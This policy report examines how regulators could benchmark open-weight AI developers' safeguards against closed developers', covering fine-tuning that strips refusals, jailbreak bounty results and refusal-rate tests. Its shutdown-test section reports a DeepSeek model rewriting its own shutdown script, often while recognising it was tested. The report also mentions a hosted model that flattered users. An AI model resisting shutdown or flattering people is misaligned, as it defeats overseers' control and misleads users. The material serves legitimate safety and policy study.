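# Benchmarking open-weight AI developers against closed developers' safeguards

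## Open weights, closed weights and what a safeguard benchmark is

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs them. Some developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Others keep the weights private and offer closed models, which people can use only through the developer's or a partner's servers. As both kinds grow more capable, regulators have to decide how much protection a developer owes the public. One option is to set a safeguard benchmark, a level of protection against which they judge every developer's safeguards. An obvious choice is the level leading developers already provide.

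A regulator might tell two developers, whose models are equally good at breaking into computer systems, to match the leading developer's safeguards. The first developer keeps its weights private. It already vets customers, filters requests, closes the accounts of people it catches attacking others, and spends heavily on protecting the weights from theft, so it can comply by doing more of the same. The second has published its weights for anyone to download. It cannot filter requests that never reach it, and guarding the weights against theft is pointless once they are public. It could offer to protect the public in some other way, and someone would then have to judge whether that works equally well, or the regulator could decide that publishing the weights was itself the breach.

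In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software exploits without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind and criticise Z.ai for releasing it without meaningful safeguards against misuse. They write for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their verdict is not neutral. They also acknowledge that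 defenders can make good use of the same abilities.

### Weights, fine-tuning and hosting

To produce a word, a language model's software turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with the model's weights, through many multiplications and additions, to calculate a score for each possible next word. Training sets the weights. A program compares the model's predictions on a large batch of text with the right answers, adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. Whatever the model has learned, including any habit of refusing dangerous requests, is stored in the weights.

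The weights are also portable. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion of them, with 42 billion active at any one step. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so someone who owns two can run it at home without anyone monitoring its use.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples, which adjusts the weights for a new purpose. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on clinical notes. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the tools that came with Meta's release, which support both supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from sample answers, and reinforcement learning, where it learns from scores on its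 own attempts. The same tools can change what the model refuses to do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a person with the weights can train away the built-in safeguards at little cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident while fine-tuning for another purpose.

In a hosted service, the model runs on somebody else's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Whoever runs the servers sees the traffic and can screen it, cut off a customer, or change the model at any time. Closed developers offer only hosted access. Open-weight developers often offer it too, as do other firms that download the weights. Meta, for example, lists Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq and several more as hosts for Muse Spark Open. The same weights can therefore reach the public through the developer's own service, through another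 firm's service with different rules, or on a private machine where no host enforces any rules.

A single developer may deserve two different marks in a comparison of safeguards. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, runs a hosted service and also publishes its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites an outside evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. A regulator can fairly easily compare the first figure with a closed competitor's. The second figure applies to someone who downloads the weights, because the filters on DeepSeek's servers are not included in the download, as Liu (2026) notes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

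Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. In software, open source means that people can read the code, change it and pass it on under a standard licence. Weights are the product of training, and nobody can rebuild a model from them without the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source software, has also published a definition for AI that asks developers for information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none met that part of the definition.

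Licences also differ. DeepSeek mostly uses the permissive MIT licence, while Meta wrote its own, with limited commercial terms. This difference matters less for safeguards, because a developer can sue people who break its licence only if it can find them. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's earlier models although the licence forbade it.

A good safeguard benchmark should account for the value of openness. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, lists the benefits: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, and build on something that no supplier can alter or withdraw. Some safety research also needs the weights. But the permanence of a release also worries AISI, because a developer that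 discovers a dangerous ability afterward cannot take the model back.

### Reasonable practicability

British safety law has dealt with a similar problem for more than seventy years, because it has to hold very different firms to one standard without writing a separate rule for each. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to control risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety specialists more often speak of reducing a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which in practice means the same.

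The phrase "reasonably practicable" got its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a mining case that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. The legal charity CASCAIDr explains in its *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) that an owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused only on showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

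So the person who creates the risk carries the burden of proof, and the scales lean toward safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, spells out the consequence for its inspectors in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis calls for a measure when its benefit exceeds its cost:

*B* > *C*

where *B* is the money value of the risk removed and *C* is the cost of removing it. Reasonable practicability calls for the measure unless *C* is grossly larger than *B*. A measure that costs £3 million and removes £2 million worth of expected harm fails the ordinary test, and the law may still demand it. HSE offers no formula for how large the excess must be, except that it grows with the size of the original risk. Its own examples are deliberately easy ones. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, and spending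 the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

Inspectors seldom do this calculation from scratch. They usually ask whether the firm follows relevant good practice, meaning the standards for controlling a given risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists its sources: official codes of practice, government guidance, technical standards, guidance from trade bodies, and sometimes unwritten custom, if it is well enough established in an industry. HSE treats good practice as the minimum and distinguishes it from "best practice", which usually means a standard above what the law requires.

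Three parts of this guidance are directly relevant to AI, although HSE wrote it for workplaces and an AI regulator would only be borrowing its structure. One is the rule on substitutes, which lets a firm control a risk in its own way if it can assure HSE that the risk is no greater than good practice would have left. In AI terms, this is an equivalent safeguard. It is judged by the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place, and doesn't have to resemble anyone else's measure. An open-weight developer could in principle pass such a test without a server-side filter, if it provided evidence that the residual risk was low enough.

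HSE also ranks kinds of protection. Good practice should rely as much as possible on removing hazards and controlling them at source, and as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. A model that never learned to design a pathogen would therefore rank above one that can design one but has a filter, provided that a developer can build the first kind.

The last part concerns high hazards, those that could harm many people in a single event. For these, the minimum may not be enough, and the firm must look for further measures and adopt any that are reasonably practicable. HSE gives more weight here to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is improbable. It also accepts that some hazards have no adequate good practice, as its *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* notes for major industrial sites. The firm then follows what good practice there is and goes back to weighing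 risk against sacrifice for the rest. Publishing the weights of a highly capable model looks like such a case. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should do it.

### The leader or the middle

An AI regulator could set its own benchmark at the leading developer's level or at the middle of the industry, but open release complicates both options.

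If the benchmark is the leading developer's safeguards, an open-weight developer cannot fully copy them, whatever its budget, because the leading developers are closed and much of what they do depends on holding the weights. HSE would also object to this method, since its guidance lists as a common fallacy the idea that a high standard becomes compulsory because a few firms have adopted it. Firms exceed the minimum for many reasons, including reputation, and HSE tells inspectors not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. A leader's safeguards are evidence of what is feasible, but someone still has to show that the cost is not grossly disproportionate for everyone else.

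A benchmark set at the middle of the industry has a different weakness in that its level depends on which developers are counted. In a ranking that Mozilla reproduces from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, dated 1 September 2026, the four most capable models were closed and the next four were open-weight, so the midpoint of the eight falls between the two groups. Counting a few more open-weight developers would make the typical safeguard for a capable model refusal training that users can remove, while counting only closed developers would make it a monitored service. The benchmark would also weaken as more developers published their weights, even if the risk from each model stayed the same.

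In Britain, good practice means the measures that a regulator, after discussion with industry, unions and others, judges good enough for a stated kind of situation. It is not defined by the leading company's level or the industry average. HSE requires good practice to state which situations it covers, so a standard written for hosted services would not automatically apply to downloadable model weights.

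### Who publishes weights in December 2026

Chinese companies supply many of the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights on 3 December 2026, in a document that also began requiring separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. An internal ethics committee must approve publication of the more capable models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It had launched the earlier Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised the weights for the end of that month. Z.ai, as described above, delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks.

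The evidence for including Alibaba on the list is older. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) described Alibaba's Qwen models as widely used by developers worldwide. Tunguz, an investor who follows the field, dated a preview of Qwen 3.8 to 19 July 2026 and included it in a coming wave of open releases. Previewing a model does not mean publishing its weights, and a regulator would need to check each Qwen model separately.

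Amazon (2026) classes Mistral Large 4 as open-weight in a comparison of current models. Its developer, the French company Mistral, has long been known for open weights. Amazon made the comparison to introduce its own model, Ergo, whose weights it published on 1 December.

Meta develops both open-weight and closed models. It first offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a product, then released the weights as Muse Spark Open after extra safety training that it says was needed for open release. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary. "Open-weight developer" is therefore a loose label, and a benchmark works better if it assesses particular releases rather than companies.

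### How far behind the open models are

The opening case assumed two equally capable models. In practice, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and the length of the lag depends on the measure and the starting date used.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first publicly available closed model that reached it. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises a similar comparison for cybersecurity by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI. AISI ran its own tests in mid-2026 on short hacking tasks and simulated company networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an average for general ability over the first months of the year.

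| Ability | Date of estimate | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General | May 2026 | Average of the leading models since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
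| Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI |

Some of the spread comes from differences in how the lag was counted. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, and the figure had grown to 93 by December only because time had passed. Epoch AI likewise counted back from October. GLM-5.3's lag would be nearer five months, well within AISI's range, if it were measured from late August, when Z.ai's announced delay ended. AISI compared release dates and found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

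Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cyber scores behind these estimates rest on only a few tests. AISI thinks it slightly understated what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer.

GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, slightly below Claude Mythos Preview at 165 and further behind the best closed models of October 2026 at 171. Given this lag, a regulator could compare an open release either with the safeguards that closed developers apply to their newest models or with those they applied months earlier, when their own models first reached the same ability. The second comparison holds capability constant. For GLM-5.3, it would use the safeguards from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic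 was letting only selected defenders use Mythos Preview.

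## Which safeguards survive publication of the weights

Choosing a closed developer and a month for comparison gives the regulator a list of safeguards to assess. How well each safeguard works after the weights are public depends mostly on how much control it requires over the computers running the model.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the American research group FAR.AI, sorts technical safeguards by how much control over the model they require. A developer can limit what a model is able to do, for instance by deleting documents on biological weapons from the training data, or train it to refuse harmful requests. It can also control the running model from outside by filtering its inputs and outputs, or decide who gets access. Deleting documents requires no control over the model after training, whereas access rules require complete control for as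 long as anyone uses it. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that filters and access rules cannot constrain people who hold the weights, so an open-weight developer can work only on the model's abilities and its trained behaviour.

Leading closed developers also rely on non-technical safeguards, such as release committees and whistleblower channels. The table sorts technical and non-technical safeguards by how publishing the weights affects them.

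| Safeguard | After publication | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Carries over whole | The developer does it before release, on its own machines |
| Choice of training data | Carries over whole | Whatever the model did not learn is missing from every copy |
| Internal governance | Carries over whole | The company decides whether to release before it releases |
| Published safety framework | Carries over whole | It commits the company, whatever the company ships |
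| Whistleblower channels | Carries over whole | They protect employees, whom open-weight developers also have |
| Refusal training | Weakened | It travels inside the weights, and anyone who holds them can train it away |
| Licence terms | Weakened | They bind only people the developer can find |
| Incident reporting | Weakened | The developer cannot see most of the use |
| Weight security | Lasts until publication | Afterwards there is nothing left to steal |
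| Input and output classifiers | Lost | They run on the developer's servers, which a private user bypasses |
| Identity checks | Lost | Nobody needs an account to run a file |
| Account bans | Lost | A banned customer can use a downloaded copy |
| Misuse monitoring | Lost | The prompts never reach the developer |
| Patching | Lost | A corrected version does not replace the copies people already have |
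| Withdrawal | Lost | The developer cannot delete other people's copies |

### What carries over

An open-weight developer can test for dangerous abilities as thoroughly as a closed one, but it must also test the model without the protections of its hosted service. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 requires staff to establish what each model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the protections available in the intended channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model has the same abilities on a server and on a private machine, but the protections differ, so it may pass for one channel and fail for the other. Before publishing a model, DeepSeek therefore tests it again with the service's protections switched off.

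Procedures for deciding on a release are just as easy to compare. Liu reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams, and that it invites outside experts when it needs them. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek keeps the people who evaluate models organisationally separate from those who release them, and that it will state in future model documentation which risks it assessed and why it published. A closed developer could adopt all of these procedures unchanged. An open-weight developer arguably needs them more, because it gets only one chance to decide on publication. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the policy's risk tiers as covering DeepSeek's unreleased models, and the committee can do little about the weights that DeepSeek published earlier.

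A safety framework is a company's written account of how it decides whether a model is safe enough to develop, release or use. The research group METR (2025) outlined what such a document contains, drawing partly on California's law and the EU's code of practice. The developer compares the results of its risk assessment with set tiers, then checks whether its mitigations are effective enough for the risk it measured. It can do this whether or not it hosts the model. But outsiders can hold a company to its framework only if they can read it. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported on 4 December that DeepSeek's policy had disappeared from the company's website a day after it went up (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). By then, readers were relying on copies others had saved.

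Whistleblower channels work the same way at open-weight and closed developers, but timing matters more at open-weight ones. An employee who believes that managers buried a bad test result can still prompt a closed developer to restrict the model after launch, whereas an open-weight developer has to receive the warning before it releases the weights.

Choices about training data still affect every copy of the model equally after the weights are published, though a determined user can try to teach a copy what the developer left out.

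### What weakens

Refusal training still works on people who make no effort to defeat it. But determined users need little skill of their own. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so an attacker may be able to download one of these. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences against tampering can at best make this laborious.

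A licence may forbid misuse, but, as the case of Meta's earlier models suggested, the people most likely to cause harm are the least likely to pay attention to it. DeepSeek's usual MIT licence doesn't forbid misuse at all. It lets anyone use, change and pass on the model for practically any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice. Licence terms have more force against established companies, which are easy to locate and have lawyers, and this matters when such companies host the model.

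Incident reporting suffers because the developer loses its main source of information. A closed developer can find misuse in its own logs, while an open-weight developer usually hears about it from a researcher, a newspaper or a host. Hosts may have good reasons not to share what they know. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that its Bedrock service keeps customers' information confidential and does not share it with the companies whose models it runs. Customers want that privacy, but as a result a developer may never learn of an attack planned with its model on Bedrock. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm.

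Incident counts can be a misleading benchmark. If the rules require developers to report the serious incidents they know about, an open-weight developer whose model did more damage than a closed competitor's could still file fewer reports.

### What ends or disappears

Weight security is fully useful until the weights are published and of no use afterward. The EU's code of practice ends its security requirement at the same point. Every other safeguard lost at publication is lost because the developer no longer controls the machine that receives the prompts.

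An example of that control comes from June 2026. Anthropic had been sending some flagged requests to a weaker model without telling the user. After a backlash, as Fortune (2026) reported, it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would see a reason. Anthropic could make this change to a model people were already using, without customers installing anything. With a downloaded model, each user would decide whether to adopt the change, and requests would not be flagged unless the user had set that up.

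DeepSeek has similar powers over its own service. It collects users' approximate location from their IP addresses, partly to detect unusual logins, according to its privacy policy as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. It can also retire hosted models. Forkast's *The Illusion of Portability* reports that DeepSeek gave three months' notice that two older hosted models would shut down permanently on 24 July 2026, leaving customers to rebuild whatever depended on them. The deadline does not apply to customers who run downloaded weights.

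Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Governments face the same limit. In June 2026 the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take down its newest model, according to a New York Times report relayed in OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis*. A similar order would achieve very little against a model that people had already downloaded.

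Patching also matters for smaller faults, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its refusal training. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that one jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro although somebody had already posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. DeepSeek can add a filter for a known jailbreak on its own service, but downloaded copies remain vulnerable, and their owners can ignore any improved version that DeepSeek publishes later.

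### Hosts, gates and bundled filters

Several arrangements fall somewhere between a monitored service and an unguarded download, and they test how well the sorting holds.

An open-weight developer's own hosted service is the easiest to compare with a closed one. DeepSeek runs the servers for its service, so it can use every server-side safeguard in the table, and a regulator can expect the same protection as from a closed service of equal ability. Good scores for the service should not offset poor scores for the downloadable weights, though, because an attacker whom DeepSeek bans can be running the same weights elsewhere the same day.

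Third-party hosts could restore some of the safeguards that publication removes, because they see the traffic and many users need them. Cisco Talos, a security research group that writes for corporate security teams, notes that buying the necessary chips can take months and that few such teams employ people who can run a large model. It also says that providers such as Baseten, Together AI, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry let customers bring their own model without adding safety refusals. Cisco Talos considers this a benefit, since security teams have legitimate reasons to ask questions that a cautious filter would block. However, dedicated capacity is often scarce, and customers who use shared machines instead may encounter these filters.

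The protection therefore varies between hosts, and even between customers of the same host. AWS offers content filtering for applications on Bedrock, but Cisco Talos recommends Bedrock to people who want to avoid such filtering. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, NVIDIA's own terms apply to its trial service for that model, alongside DeepSeek's MIT licence. Hosts may also be running a less safe version of a model than the developer released. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a firm may accidentally make a model less safe while fine-tuning it, then offer the result to others.

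A regulator could impose duties on the hosts directly. A developer could achieve part of the same effect by making filters a condition of its licence for commercial hosting, because the large hosts are easy to identify and have a lot to lose. DeepSeek gives up that option by using the MIT licence. Either approach would work only against attackers who lack the money or skill to run a large model themselves. The number who can run one will probably grow, given that Meta's latest open-weight model already fits on two desktop computers.

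Developers can also release classifiers with the weights, as separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Casper and colleagues think these can be very valuable to release, but that a user with access to the model can trivially disable them. How much they protect therefore depends on what the user wants. A school that downloads a model for its pupils has every reason to leave the filter on, and doesn't have to build its own. Bundled classifiers deserve credit for protecting against accidents and casual misuse, but almost none for stopping a determined attacker. They might also make filtering cheaper for third-party hosts, which would then have less reason to go without it.

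With a gated download, the developer checks people's identity before letting them have the weights. This preserves the identity check, but it happens only once, and a single recipient who shares the file can defeat it. Suppose that each of *n* approved recipients has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

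If each recipient's chance of leaking the weights, *p*, is one in a thousand, gating fails about 2% of the time with 20 recipients and about 63% of the time with 1,000. Real recipients will differ in how careful they are, but the risk still rises with their number. Gating can protect a model that goes to a few trusted laboratories, but it mostly delays the spread of one that goes to everyone who fills in a form. The licence also has to forbid redistribution, which the MIT licence expressly allows. Even if the weights leak, the developer still has a list of users to warn if it later discovers a fault.

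The last awkward case is the period before publication, when only the company's own staff use the model or customers can reach it only through the company's service. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both went through such a period. The model is then closed in every respect that matters here, and the developer can guard the weights, monitor its staff's use and shut the model down. Theft can still do harm during this period, even if the developer plans to publish later. Anyone who had stolen Muse Spark's weights early would have had a version without Meta's extra safety training. The planned release might also never happen if the final tests go badly. It is therefore fair to hold open-weight developers to closed developers' security standards for as long as they keep a model's weights private.

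### The shutdown test

Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, ran the same set of tests on a DeepSeek model with the protections of DeepSeek's service on and off (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026). It tested the version that DeepSeek released on 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, agreed its fee in advance, and did not let DeepSeek review, revise or veto the findings.

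According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the report includes 36 evaluations, of which 16 measured the model's abilities, 13 its behaviour and 7 its resistance to attack. The evaluations covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The testers compared V4 Pro with its predecessor and models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

For the shutdown test, the testers gave the model a task in a working environment that also contained a script to switch it off when the task was done. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and then carried on working. The failure rate on this test was 40% without DeepSeek's guardrails and 12% with them, so the guardrails prevented about seven in ten failures.

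Concordia AI found that the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Faisal puts the figure at 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. The model resisted anyway, but a model that suspects a test may resist more or less in ordinary work. Faisal also notes that the public summary doesn't give the number of cases behind either rate. If there were 25 cases in each condition, the true difference could plausibly be between 5 and 51 percentage points. If there were 400, it could be between 22 and 34.

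The testers reached the model through a programming interface and did not alter it. The 40% therefore applies to the model as DeepSeek trained it, without outer protections. A person who downloads the weights can get a better or worse result. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a newer DeepSeek model could also disable software meant to shut it down. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) cites figures from Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, for one such model, V4.1-Flash-1017. The model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of tests when it had only a warning that it was about to be stopped, and in less than 3% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the model and the test were different, but they suggest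 that part of the protection may come from a simple sentence in the instructions, which anyone can write.

A hospital that runs the model privately will gladly add that sentence, since it wants to be able to turn its own system off. Losing server-side protection is more serious when the user is the source of the danger, because an attacker with a private copy has no reason to restore it. Concordia AI reports that guardrails improved the model's scores on attacks meant to bypass its safeguards by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the area, with the largest gain in biology.

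### Comparing by release channel

Concordia AI concludes that the safety of DeepSeek's V4 Pro depends on how people deploy it. With guardrails on, the model performed at least as well as the comparable open-weight models in the study, but without them it broke safety rules much more often. DeepSeek's hosted service and its published weights therefore need separate scores.

Some testers already assess the weights separately from the hosted service. The security company CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1 for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* so that protections on DeepSeek's app or programming interface would not affect the results. The cloud company Ubicloud leaves out of its safety scores any prompt that a provider blocked before it reached the model, and reports those cases separately. Leaving out blocked prompts is the right method for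 judging the weights, but it would be too harsh for judging a hosted service, because blocking prompts is part of the protection that its users and the public get.

A fair comparison has to cover each channel and then consider them together. The total risk from one model can be written roughly as

*R* = *H* + *pW*

where *H* is the risk from hosted use, *W* is the risk if outsiders hold the weights, and *p* is the probability that they get them. Classifiers, bans and monitoring reduce *H*. Weight security reduces *p*, and changes to the model itself can reduce *W*. For an open-weight model *p* is 1, so the full value of *W* counts, before any allowance for similar models that people could already download. For a closed model *p* is the chance of a theft or leak, which is small only if the company's security is good. A regulator that asks an open-weight developer to test its model without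 guardrails should therefore want the same test from a closed developer, together with evidence of how well it protects the weights.

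## How much protection closed safeguards give, and what would equal it

An open-weight developer that cannot copy a closed developer's safeguards can still try to match their effect. A regulator judging whether it has succeeded needs to know how well the closed safeguards work in practice, because a substitute only has to do as well as they do, and they let some misuse through.

### What counts as equivalent

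An equivalent safeguard is a different measure that leaves no more residual risk than the one it replaces. In the notation of the previous section, an open release is equivalent to a closed release of the same ability if

*H*(open) + *W*(open) ≤ *H*(closed) + *p* × *W*(closed)

where *p* is the chance that outsiders get hold of the closed developer's weights, and both sides cover the same number of years. A closed developer with poor weight security has a larger total on the right and is easier to equal, so a regulator should take its benchmark from one that guards its weights well.

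Because risk is hard to measure, a regulator may instead compare which safeguards developers use, how much they spend on safety, or how they do on a checklist, but these are poor substitutes. The same classifier gives far less protection once attackers can switch it off. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, and a bigger safety budget at Z.ai would not by itself have raised that cost. A checklist would credit both Z.ai and Anthropic with refusal training, although their models respond very differently to the same attacks.

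Residual risk depends on how many people attempt misuse, how many succeed and how much harm each success does, added up over the years people use the model. A safeguard can change that total in several ways, which give five points of comparison.

| Point of comparison | What the regulator needs to know | Effect on residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it stops | Does it stop skilled people, or only novices? | Skilled attackers are fewer but can usually do more harm |
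| Effort to defeat it | How much time, money and expertise does an attacker need? | Fewer attackers succeed when the effort is high |
| Whether anyone notices | Can the developer see an attempt? | A developer can ban people it catches and warn their targets |
| Repair | Can the developer restore the protection for every user after a failure? | A failure lasts for days instead of years |
| Duration | How long does the protection hold as attackers' tools improve? | Harm accumulates for as long as people use the model |

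A regulator should not average scores on these points, because some matter only in combination. For example, a safeguard that takes a month to defeat but can never be repaired may give less protection than one that is defeated in a day and repaired the next.

### How hard closed filters are to beat

Some of the most detailed figures on closed safeguards come from Anthropic's own staff. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about which content is acceptable. Anthropic generates artificial examples from these rules and trains classifiers on those examples.

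The company's previous system used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer on its own. The newer system reads the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes it, so it can catch an answer that looks harmless by itself but is harmful in context. Running a large classifier on all the traffic takes a lot of compute, so a lighter first stage checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on numbers the main model already produces while writing its answer, which adds very little compute.

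Anthropic tested each system by asking outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability whenever one method got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries |
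|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

Some of the fall from 19 vulnerabilities to 9 could be luck, because the numbers are so small. Testers found four methods that got answers to all eight questions against the previous generation, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such method against the classifier that reads prompt and answer together, and it took 100 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

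These filters should therefore stop almost all novices, but a determined expert may still get through. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The tests also required attackers to find one method that worked for all eight answers, so someone who needs only one of those answers has an easier task. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that other closed models' protections have also failed under testing.

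For hacking, the best available comparison is between GLM-5.3 and Claude models, because GLM-5.3 is nearly as able as Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, which Vonk summarises, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Fasano and colleagues found that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the attacks, and the result covers only simple techniques.

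Even this comparison favours GLM-5.3. The closed model that matches it in ability is Mythos Preview, and an attacker would have had to get into Project Glasswing before trying to jailbreak it. Restricting access to a short list of vetted users is much harder for an open release to match than a filter is. Defenders in the programme, meanwhile, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

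### What refusal rates show

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web, which cites a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

The gap matters for casual misuse. A person with no knowledge of jailbreaks could get GLM-5.2's help with these tasks just by asking, while Opus 4.7 would have refused. But the result depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose and how they word them.

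*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a model's refusal rate can depend on which requests are tested. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, gave the model 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, without the malicious framing, and it refused none. Z.ai and a critic could therefore report very different refusal rates for this model and both be accurate.

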